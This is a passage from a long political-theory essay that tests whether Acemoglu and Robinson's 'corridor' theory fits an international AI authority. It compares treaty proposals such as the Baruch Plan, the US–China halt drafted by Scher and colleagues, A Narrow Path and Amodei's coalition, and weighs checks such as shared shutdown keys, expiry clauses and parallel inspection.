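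Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments could adopt at short notice, ways to shut down models, and formal crisis powers for national AI safety institutes. They want domestic emergency powers to remain under democratic control, but most of their proposals would make the authorities more capable. Those acting as the counterweight would therefore have to prepare as well.

#### When emergency powers last

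In the model, a shock is a single jump, but an international body may later lose the emergency powers it gained. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines how such bodies stretch the limits of their powers during crises. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of a related book for E-International Relations, compares powers that lasted with powers that governments later restricted.

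After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council began making general laws for all states, and it also froze the assets of Yassin Kadi and other suspects. It kept its lawmaking power and used it again in 2004, but it had to accept limits on its power to freeze suspects' assets, partly because of the *Kadi* litigation. The United States and most of the Council's other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their support cannot explain why only one was limited.

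Kreuder-Sonnen explains this by proportionality. An emergency power tends to last if its supporters persuade others that the danger continues, that the power works and that its drawbacks are acceptable. Opponents are most likely to succeed when the fear has faded and the power violates widely accepted individual rights. The Council's laws limited the freedom of states while fear of terrorism was high. Its sanctions list denied identifiable people a fair hearing, and opposition to the list was strongest after that fear had declined.

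The WHO's members made permanent many of the powers it had assumed during the SARS outbreak of 2003, but they restricted its authority after critics accused it of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. The University of Jena's *Research Projects* reports that emergency powers are likely to become normal unless opponents show them to be disproportionate. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, add that using emergency powers once makes it easier to treat later problems as emergencies.

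These findings come from a few cases, and it is hard to measure how persuasive an argument was separately from whether it won. Applied to AI, they suggest that emergency licensing and inspection would probably last, because they would mainly burden governments and companies, and officials could point to a continuing danger that outsiders could not check. Shutting down chips might provoke more resistance if it closed hospitals or banks, because the victims would be easy to identify. A false alarm could also discredit the authority, as swine flu damaged the WHO's credibility.

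### How AI changes the race

Automation could weaken one of the few checks people would have on an AI authority by reducing its need for staff. If AI systems examined data-centre records, compared them with electricity use and chip deliveries, and wrote the inspection reports, the authority would employ fewer inspectors who could refuse an abusive order or tell a journalist about it.

An authority that automates monitoring still needs some cooperation. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. An AI authority that relied on governments to punish violations could have the same problem.

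AI could also help citizens and small states. A ministry with no AI specialists could use a model to examine the authority's tests, look for errors in a risk assessment or draft an appeal. Campaigners could use one to search thousands of pages of inspection records in many languages. This would weaken the authority's control over definitions and technical facts. Barnett and Finnemore see such control as a main source of bureaucratic power.

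The worked example shows why it matters which side gains more from AI. The authority starts at 0.7 and the counterweight at 0.35, with starting marginal costs of 0.4 and 0.42, and they grow together. If AI lowers only the authority's cost, to 0.3, the counterweight grows briefly, then falls behind and disappears. If AI lowers both costs by 0.1, they again grow together.

Small states would still depend heavily on the countries that lead in AI. A government that rented an AI analyst from an American company could lose access to it during a dispute with the US government. Models that anyone can download would reduce this dependence, although running the best of them at scale still takes a lot of computing power.

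Better analysis also can't replace the ability to act together. AI can help a campaign translate its appeals and coordinate its members, but it can also help opponents flood the campaign with fake supporters or identify its organisers. Even a very good model can only analyse the information it gets, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. If an authority obtained that data and kept it secret, it would gain far more from automated analysis than the people trying to check its work would.

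## Proposed designs for an international AI authority and the checks in them

An authority strong enough to stop any violator would need powers that its members could not easily block, which gives governments a reason not to create one. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy. Recent proposals for AI address it in different ways, mostly by changing who can block a decision.

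### The Baruch Plan

The first version of the atomic plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal. In their report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, they argued that inspection alone would fail. A government with its own uranium plants would always be close to having a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it intended. They therefore proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants, and license safer work to others.

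The consultants also considered the possibility that a government would seize the plants on its territory. They wanted the authority to spread its plants among countries, so that other countries would have similar plants within reach and no one would gain a decisive lead.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He also proposed keeping the veto.

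The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Each proposal required one side to disarm first. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes in any international body of the time, so it saw an authority it could not block as one the United States would control. Acheson thought the veto clause was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. Better drafting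 might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945.

### A halt run by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that keeps the veto Baruch wanted to remove. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

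The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It prohibits new runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

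The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus. It would set the budget, which its members would fund, and could appoint and dismiss the head of a technical body that runs the system. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to join its discussions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably accept inspections through a separate arrangement without joining the treaty.

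#### Could it stop a violator?

The authority could probably stop most countries, because its two founders, the United States and China, could together cut off their chip supply and impose sanctions. It would have more trouble stopping the founders themselves, because a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus and either founder could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country needs broad support to stop an inspection.

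Scher and colleagues rely on rivalry between the United States and China to fill this gap. Each country would keep its own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If China found a hidden American laboratory, it could not force an inspection, but it could publish the evidence, retaliate or resume its own training.

Whether that would be enough depends on what the two governments want. If both would rather stop together than race ahead alone, each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped. If one would rather race while the other waits, it will cheat unless the penalty is large. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a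 Disastrous Mistake*, take the opposite view and begin by noting how much AI could increase a state's power, which is also the main reason a government might cheat.

#### Could anyone stop it?

Either of the two founders could veto action by the authority, but no other country could. Leaving would not help the other countries much, because the treaty denies non-members the AI chips and chipmaking equipment that members may use under supervision. In terms of the exit dilemma, every country would lose a lot by leaving except the two that already have a veto.

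The veto also makes the halt hard to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the council would have to decide to lift it, so either founder could use its veto to keep the restrictions indefinitely, even if every other government thought the danger had passed.

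The authority would also need power over research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, less than half the level at which monitoring begins. The treaty therefore bans conducting, teaching or publishing research that makes training much more efficient. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

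Scher and colleagues regret these restrictions but see no way to make the halt last without them. The corridor theory suggests another drawback, because the researchers under observation would be the people best able to dispute the authority's technical claims. If nobody outside the authority could legally study the subject, that expertise would gradually disappear.

The authority would need still more power if governments waited. When Scher and colleagues assessed existing models in August 2025, the models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence, so monitoring training was enough. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. If finished models can do the dangerous research themselves, the authority must also monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues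 acknowledge would be more invasive.

They also answer the objection that their plan would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could misuse central monitoring of chips and researchers, but think the alternative is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. This is a reasonable argument for a halt if their forecast is right, but it leaves open who would restrain the United States and China if the two countries agreed to abuse the system, for example by using inspections to watch critics of both governments.

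### Joint laboratories and safety institutes

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also begins with a ban on superintelligence, which would last 20 years. National regulators would license large models and could stop training runs or, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. The plan calls for these regulators to be adequately independent of politicians. That would be hard to achieve in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party, so international inspectors would have to make up for the lack of independence.

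The plan's later phases add an international commission, a tribunal and a joint laboratory called GUARD, which would develop advanced AI under the commission's supervision. The tribunal could restrain GUARD as long as it needed governments. But the same treaty would prevent rivals from catching up, so GUARD could become the sole developer at the top of the ladder of powers.

A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD, the laboratory it proposes, could raise money by selling shares in itself and subscriptions to its models. Investors might then support the plan, but member governments would lose control of GUARD's budget. Frederick William of Prussia became similarly independent of his Estates once he could collect taxes himself.

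Researchers at Forethought have proposed modelling a joint project on the satellite consortium Intelsat instead. The United States founded Intelsat with a small group of partners in 1964 and at first held about 61 per cent of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. This is a rare example of a dominant country giving up control of an advanced technology project. But the United States needed the other members, because a satellite network is of little use without other countries to receive the calls. An AI laboratory with a large lead might not need its partners in the same way.

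*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving more power to existing bodies. Its treaty would set a compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would have to enforce the pause, so the network could stop a company more easily than it could stop a government determined to support one. This dependence on governments would also make the network one of the easiest authorities to restrain.

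Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds a way to put pressure on governments. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulators, and a Secure Chips Agreement would limit access to advanced chips to countries that accept oversight. Like any threat to chip supplies, this would work best against importers, and it would become less effective against China if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

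### A coalition of democracies

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a smaller group, a coalition of democracies, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition would coordinate rules allowing governments to block a frontier model, or withdraw one already in use, if independent assessors found unacceptable risks. It would also share chips among its members and limit adversaries' access to them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November 2026 essay, focuses on principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic.

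Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the group would lack verification and legitimacy. Its members could not see what was happening in other countries, where some of the most dangerous work might take place. Those countries would also have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that the June essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor defences against cyberattacks.

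Ryan also argues in the coalition's favour that biological and cyber work has always been difficult to inspect. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early. He wants a UN process on verification, a central role for the most exposed countries in setting standards, and a body with broad membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

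A broader body would be better at finding violations, but more of its members would be autocracies. The coalition would answer to voters, courts and journalists at home, but not to people in Nairobi or Shanghai whose access to AI depended on its decisions. Amodei treats universal participation as a longer-term aim, so the existing members would control the terms on which others could join.

### The designs compared

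The last two columns of the table apply the corridor's two requirements. The judgements are inferences from each design's powers and voting rules.

| Design | Main powers | Who decides | Could it stop a violator? | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Own mines and plants, punish violators | Member states, with no veto over punishment | Yes on paper, but only by war against a great power | A majority, but no single country |
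| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | Most countries, but not reliably its founders | Either founder, but nobody else |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban superintelligence, run a joint laboratory | A commission of governments, with a tribunal | Yes, if the main AI powers join | Members, until the laboratory no longer needs them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models and pause development | National safety institutes | Companies more easily than governments | Any government asked to enforce a pause |
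| Belfield | Monitor regulators, withhold chips | Governments, especially those with chipmakers | Countries that import chips | Chipmaking countries |
| Amodei's coalition | Block models, withhold chips | Democratic governments | Members by law, outsiders only slowly | Members' voters and courts, but not outsiders |

None of the designs gives citizens a vote. The authorities that most people could restrain would also find it hardest to stop a government.

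### Checks that work without the authority's help

A check has force if outsiders can change something by refusing to cooperate, even when the authority disagrees with them. By this standard, the most promising checks control equipment, information or the date a power ends.

#### Shared control of shutdowns

Suppose five parties each hold part of the key for disabling chips, and each would approve a justified shutdown 90 per cent of the time and an abusive one 30 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, a justified shutdown succeeds about 99 per cent of the time and an abusive one 16 per cent. If four must agree, the figures are 92 and 3 per cent. If all five must agree, they are 59 and 0.2 per cent.

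These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the parties decide independently. If three of the five were allies who always voted together, the chance of an abusive shutdown under the three-vote rule would nearly double, to 30 per cent. Who holds the keys therefore matters as much as how many keys there are.

The effect reverses if chips stop whenever a licence expires. When all five parties must approve a renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. Scher and colleagues use this kind of rule for new training runs, where a refusal only delays a project. The same rule would be much more dangerous for a hospital that already relied on AI.

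#### Power over the building

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries, and an international AI authority could do the same with its data centres. A host government could then cut off the electricity to the data centres on its territory without anyone's permission. This power would restrain a joint laboratory better than a treaty clause, as long as the laboratory could not copy its models to another site.

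*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that governments will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival lasting dominance, first with cyberattacks and in extreme cases by attacking data centres. The same threat could restrain an international authority. But a government could also use it to stop legitimate safety work, and a government that misread a rival's project could start a war. Only states with strong militaries or skilled hackers could use the threat.

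#### Expiry

In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training and research if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either founder can therefore end the measure by withholding approval, even without a majority. The treaty would also have to stop the official from issuing nearly the same order when the first one lapses.

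The main restrictions have no deadline for renewal. If they expired every five years, for example, the authority would have to keep persuading governments that the danger remained. If renewal required consensus, a single country could end the halt by refusing, perhaps because it had secretly prepared to race. Renewal by a large majority would be safer, although the United States and China might not accept a rule that let others overrule them.

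#### Parallel inspection

If several governments have their own inspectors, the authority cannot easily hide or invent evidence. In Scher and colleagues' design, only the United States and China have this protection. Smaller countries could pool their specialists, as Brazil and Argentina did in 1991 when they created a joint nuclear agency. Each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also inspects those sites, but the two countries do not rely on it alone for information about them.

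More inspectors mean more opportunities to spy. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered about three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Scher and colleagues suggest a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would probably lead to a similar argument.

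### Checks that depend on someone else

Other designs describe limits well but need someone with the power to enforce them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, for example, proposes a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. These bodies could still collude if the council appointed and paid the people in all the others.

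Complaint rights have a similar weakness. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, researchers can ask the technical body's research division to clarify or change the boundary of the ban, but that same division set the boundary. Researchers would have more power if a restriction lapsed whenever the division failed to give reasons by a deadline, or if they could appeal to a court outside the technical body.

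The treaty's protection for whistleblowers is stronger. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, forbids retaliation against them and their families, and requires members to offer them asylum. Rivalry makes the promise of asylum somewhat more credible, since the United States would have a strong motive to shelter a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret training run, and China could do the same for an American. However, the treaty's examples of what people might report are all violations by governments or developers, such as concealing chips or making false declarations. Someone who discovered that inspectors were stealing trade secrets might not be protected. The treaty should explicitly cover misconduct by the authority and let people report it to a body the authority does not control.

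A citizens' assembly could bring in people who are neither officials nor campaigners. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. She wants it to influence the pace of AI development, but a similar assembly could also supervise an international AI authority. Governments could ignore the assembly if it only gave advice, but they would have to persuade it if the authority's powers expired without its approval.

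Governments would have to agree to such a rule, and some would try to control who took part. Members would need protection at home, because a Chinese member who voted to end a power that the Chinese government wanted to keep would have to return to China afterwards.

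## Whether the analogy holds, premise by premise

Anyone who wanted to extend the corridor theory to an international AI authority would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The authority has capacity of its own.
2. Some counterweight outside it can act collectively.
3. The authority and the counterweight cannot easily escape each other.
4. Their contest makes both of them stronger.
5. The result protects people and not merely governments.

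If all five premises are true, an authority could be powerful without becoming despotic. If the authority has no capacity, there is nothing to restrain. If it has capacity but any other premise is false, nobody, or only governments, might be able to control its power.

### The domestic analogy

International relations scholars have long argued about reasoning of this kind. Hedley Bull rejected the domestic analogy in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966). He defined it as the argument that because people must "stand in awe of a common power" to live in peace, states must do so too. Suganami's *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) quotes Bull's complaint that relying on analogies is "a sign of infancy in a subject". Suganami's *The domestic analogy debate*, the first chapter of a 1989 book, cites Hans Morgenthau's remark that applying domestic legal experience to international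 law was the "main stock in trade" of modern international thought.

In his doctoral thesis, *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945* (1986), Suganami used the term more broadly, for any argument that legal and political principles from within states can usefully be applied to relations between them. The corridor argument is a domestic analogy only in this broader sense. The argument is that if governments create a powerful body, something could restrain it as society restrains a state, not that states need a ruler. Bull's case against a common power therefore does not settle whether the analogy holds, but the differences between states and people still do.

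Thomas Hobbes thought that states could manage without a ruler above them. He believed that states protect their subjects' work even when they are hostile to one another, so people suffer less from the lack of a world ruler than from the lack of a state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *World Government*, 2006). Spinoza added that a state can always keep watch, whereas a person has to sleep and grows old. Nuclear weapons weakened this argument by making states more vulnerable. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compared states before the nuclear age to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. Frontier AI could make states more vulnerable still if it made pathogens or cyberattacks easier to produce.

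States share citizens' vulnerability but differ from them in being few, unequal and armed, and in already ruling over people. Their small number and their weapons make it easier for them to resist an authority, but their inequality and their power over their own people make them less likely to do so on everyone's behalf.

### The authority's own capacity

A governing body can have capacity even if its members keep their own armed forces. Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995) describes the United States between 1787 and 1861 as an example. The states kept militias and the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but it ran a national postal service and collected customs duties, which supplied most of its revenue. An AI authority that collected its own fees, employed its own experts and held the keys to locked chips might have comparable capacity without an army.

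But the federal government could act directly on individuals, which an AI authority probably could not. Its predecessor, the Congress of the Confederation, could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* 15 that a government which gives orders to other governments, instead of to individuals, can enforce them only by force of arms. The new government collected duties directly from merchants in the ports. An AI authority would usually have to work through governments. If the American government shielded a laboratory, only China or a large coalition could put serious pressure on the United States, so they, rather than the authority, would hold the capacity to enforce its rules.

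Locked chips would be the main exception. Without them, the premise is plausible for countries that import their chips and doubtful for the United States and China.

### A counterweight that can act

Hobbes thought people were equal enough that the weakest could kill the strongest, by trickery or with allies, so even a strong person has something to gain from joining others. States lack this rough equality. The United States could resist an AI authority alone, while Kenya might fail even with a dozen allies. Governments strong enough to act alone have little need for a coalition, and most of the others would add little to its strength.

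A large movement also survives the loss of a few members, as a strike does when one worker in a thousand goes back to work. But a coalition of governments that lost the United States would lose most of its computing power.

Governments have the advantage of already being organised. Wendt expects small and middle-sized states to federate if great powers keep ignoring them, and a shared team of AI inspectors would be a modest first step. Governments could therefore act as a counterweight when the authority threatened a great power. If it threatened only weaker countries, those countries would have to build most of the counterweight themselves, and citizens' groups could offer them publicity and expertise but little force.

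### Ties between the two sides

Most people cannot leave their state, and the state needs their work and taxes. Governments would be in a similar position under an AI authority in one respect. A government could leave the treaty, but other countries' AI might still harm it, and it could lose access to information about its rivals' laboratories. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the treaty took effect in 1970. This is limited evidence that leaving is difficult, because most members never wanted a nuclear weapon and so had little reason to leave.

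The exit dilemma is the main difficulty, since ties strong enough to hold a determined developer also expose other members to abuse. Wendt finds a related gap in collective security, under which states promise to defend one another but nobody has the right to stop a member from leaving and rearming. The American union had no agreed answer to the problem of exit either, and it took a civil war to bring back the eleven states that seceded in 1860 and 1861.

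Dependence also has to be mutual. Kenya might rely on the authority for its chips, but the authority would lose little if Kenya left. A body that can ignore its opponents has little reason to respond to them, so the Red Queen race would not start.

### What the contest builds

Immanuel Kant came close to describing the Red Queen effect in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that lasting peace would come from the balance of states and their "most vigorous competition", whereas despotism brings peace by weakening everyone. However, he was thinking about relations between states rather than between an authority and its members.

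Kant also described how such competition goes wrong. Standing armies lead states to compete over numbers of soldiers, with no natural limit, until peace costs more than a short war, so he counted the armies themselves as a cause of war. A race between state and society, by contrast, can produce tax offices, schools and unions, which remain useful after a particular dispute ends. Governments that resisted an AI authority could build review teams and expert staff, or hidden data centres and hacking units. Both would count as capacity in the formal model, but only the review teams and expert staff would help hold the authority accountable.

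The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 Additional Protocol, which strengthened nuclear inspections, and the European Union's long development suggest that a productive race between an international authority and its member states is possible. Both relied on governments that expected to win some arguments inside the institution. A government that expected to lose every vote would have more reason to hide things from the authority. Rivalry could also distract members from keeping the authority in check. If the United States and China spend most of their resources preparing for each other, neither may pay much attention to what the authority does to anyone else.

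### People and their governments

An authority that dominated governments would probably dominate their citizens too, so governments that protect themselves may protect their people by accident. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) offers a more principled defence, explaining that for Kant a state is a group of individuals who organise themselves politically, and its rights depend on theirs. On this view, a government can make claims against an international authority only on behalf of its people.

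Real governments often make such claims for themselves. Kant's rules for peace forbid any state to interfere by force in another's constitution or government. A similar clause in an AI treaty would stop the authority from meddling in a country's politics, but also from helping citizens whose government used AI to spy on them.

The American union shows that the interests of member states can differ greatly from those of the people living in them. Its states restrained one another and the federal government for more than 70 years. Under the same system, nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and the slaveholding states used their share of power to protect slavery. By Philip Pettit's test, the states were fairly secure from domination, while the enslaved people had no protection from it. This premise is the weakest of the five, because the other four could all be true of an arrangement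 that served only governments.

### Restraint without a world state

Deudney calls the American system a "negarchy", an order that rests on mutual restraint. He contrasts it with anarchy, in which nobody has authority, and hierarchy, in which somebody commands. The system depended less on the power to act than on what John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery and states' rights, called "the power of preventing or arresting action". Weapons were part of the system. In *Federalist* 46, James Madison calculated that a federal army could have at most 30,000 men and would face state militias of nearly half a million.

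Deudney's later book, *Bounding Power*, argues that technology has widened the area over which people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, and that a "mutually restraining world government" is now necessary. He wants its units to keep enough power to restrain one another and the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since described the idea of a hierarchical world state as impractical and conceptually dead. In a 2008 review, Takashi Inoguchi objected that the book does not explain how the world would reach a mutually restraining government, or why nuclear powers would give up their weapons. The Civil War raises a further doubt, since a system of armed restraint has no peaceful way to settle who has final authority.

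Kant relied on a voluntary federation. He thought reason pointed towards a world republic, but that states would reject one in practice, so he settled for a league to prevent war as a "negative surrogate". In his view, states had outgrown the compulsion that brings individuals under a government, because they already had laws of their own. He also feared a single world ruler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected laws to lose their force as a government's range increased, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. This would be, in corridor terms, a change from a despotic Leviathan to an absent one.

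Kant expected much of the restraint on war to come from within the member states. Citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they would have to fight in it and pay for it, while a ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets or hunting. His federation therefore needs republics as members, and he hoped it would spread from one powerful republic to others.

A third approach has no central body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and groups of cities. For AI, different bodies could assess the science, set standards, share benefits and protect security, each with the members that suit its task. They could also start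 work before governments agreed on a treaty.

The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that a decentralised system can leave gaps and let governments choose whichever forum suits them best. It also makes governments harder to hold to account. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), Schiff notes that decentralised institutions may be less vulnerable to failure or capture, while a central one can be simpler to take part in. Simpler participation matters for citizens' groups, which have small budgets and would have to follow dozens of bodies in a decentralised system. Carnegie also judged that the search for a single institution had faded, but by September 2026 some national leaders were considering one again.

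### The case that a world state is inevitable

Wendt thinks any arrangement short of a world state is temporary. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and fight when they are denied this, and that competition between states makes weapons more destructive and war less tolerable. He expects these two pressures to lead states to recognise one another, then settle disputes peacefully, then defend one another collectively, and finally form a world state, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. As evidence of a trend towards consolidation, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and about 200 when he wrote, although decolonisation had recently increased the number.

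His world state could be quite loose. It could leave culture and local politics alone and use national armies under a common command. He suggests that a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify.

Wendt's central argument resembles Pettit's point about the kind master. He says recognition that nobody can enforce is not really recognition, because it depends on the goodwill of the stronger party. He answers Kant's fear of despotism in two ways. First, a world empire that denied people equality would provoke revolts and could not last. Second, sovereign states already use violence against outsiders without answering to them, which he also regards as a kind of despotism.

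The second reply understates the danger of concentration. Deudney quotes John Locke's view that a person is worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate men. Wendt's first reply assumes that revolt remains possible. A ruler with automated surveillance and armies might be able to deny recognition indefinitely, so AI could remove the pressure that is supposed to make despotism unstable.

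### An order to halt a training run

Suppose an authority can inspect American data centres and has the legal power to forbid training runs. Its experts conclude that a new run could produce a system nobody can control, and they order the laboratory to stop. The American government thinks they have exaggerated the danger and fears that China will take the lead. None of the writers discusses such a case, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their theories.

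| Account | What would probably happen | What the outcome would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor theory | A bargain if the sides were evenly matched, otherwise defiance or submission | The capacity of the authority and of those resisting it |
| Deudney | The run would stop if other governments could block it | Who controlled chips, electricity and weapons |
| Kant | The American government would decide for itself | Whether citizens had a say in the decision |
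| Carnegie Endowment | Different bodies would give different answers | Which of them the government chose to follow |
| Wendt | Defiance at first, with binding rules much later | How vulnerable the great powers became |

The corridor theory's most distinctive prediction is about the years after the order. In a balanced contest, Washington might suspend the run, send its own scientists to check the evidence and win a right of review. The authority, in turn, might hire better testers to defend its next decision. If Washington ignored the order, other governments would have less reason to fund the authority. If the authority shut down the chips and nobody could object, its next order would meet less resistance, whether or not it was justified.

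For Deudney, the arrangements in place before an order to stop a run would matter more than the order itself. If a run could not start without keys held by several governments, stopping it would not require a confrontation. Without such a block, the dispute could resemble the one in 1832, when South Carolina declared federal tariffs void. Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to use force but also lowered the tariffs, and the state backed down. That compromise held, but the disagreement over whether states or the federal government had the final say lasted until the Civil War.

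Kant's mechanism would barely operate under present rules. Citizens can restrain a war because their representatives have to approve it, but a company can start a training run without any legislature's approval. A law requiring legislative consent for the largest runs would come closer to what Kant described. The mechanism would still fail if voters expected to share the gains from winning the AI race and underestimated the risk.

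In a regime complex, a scientific panel might call the training run dangerous, a standards body might refuse to certify the model, and an American-led coalition might declare it safe. Insurers and foreign customers could make the project less profitable, which might change a company's plans over several years, but a dangerous run could finish in months. The process Wendt describes is even slower. His account explains why a great power would refuse and why weaker states would keep pressing it, but not how to stop this run.

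### What the corridor theory adds and misses

The rival accounts are mostly about how to divide or limit power. The corridor theory also covers whether the restraint will keep up as power grows. A veto over large data centres protects other countries only while dangerous training needs large data centres. If better algorithms made small ones sufficient, the veto would still be in the treaty but would no longer prevent dangerous training. The theory therefore implies that the counterweight needs continual funding, for instance by increasing the budget for independent reviewers whenever the inspectors' budget increases.

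Acemoglu and Robinson also differ from Kant on how strong an authority should be. He feared that a world government would be oppressive and then ineffective, whereas they give reasons to think that people will accept and support a more capable body if they can control it. An authority too weak to stop the training run would leave everyone exposed to the laboratory, so it would not be a safe compromise.

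Deudney's theory deals with force better than the corridor theory does. In the formal model, each contest produces a winner and another round follows, but a nuclear war could leave nothing to contest. His focus on who can physically block whom also suits AI, where a few factories make the most advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment's approach allows for companies and for several bodies with different members, while the corridor theory has to fit them all into two roles, state and society.

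The roles of state and society fit the rivalry between the United States and China least well. Each country might want the authority to be strong enough to stop the other's training runs but too weak to stop its own. Neither the state nor society has such a preference in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.
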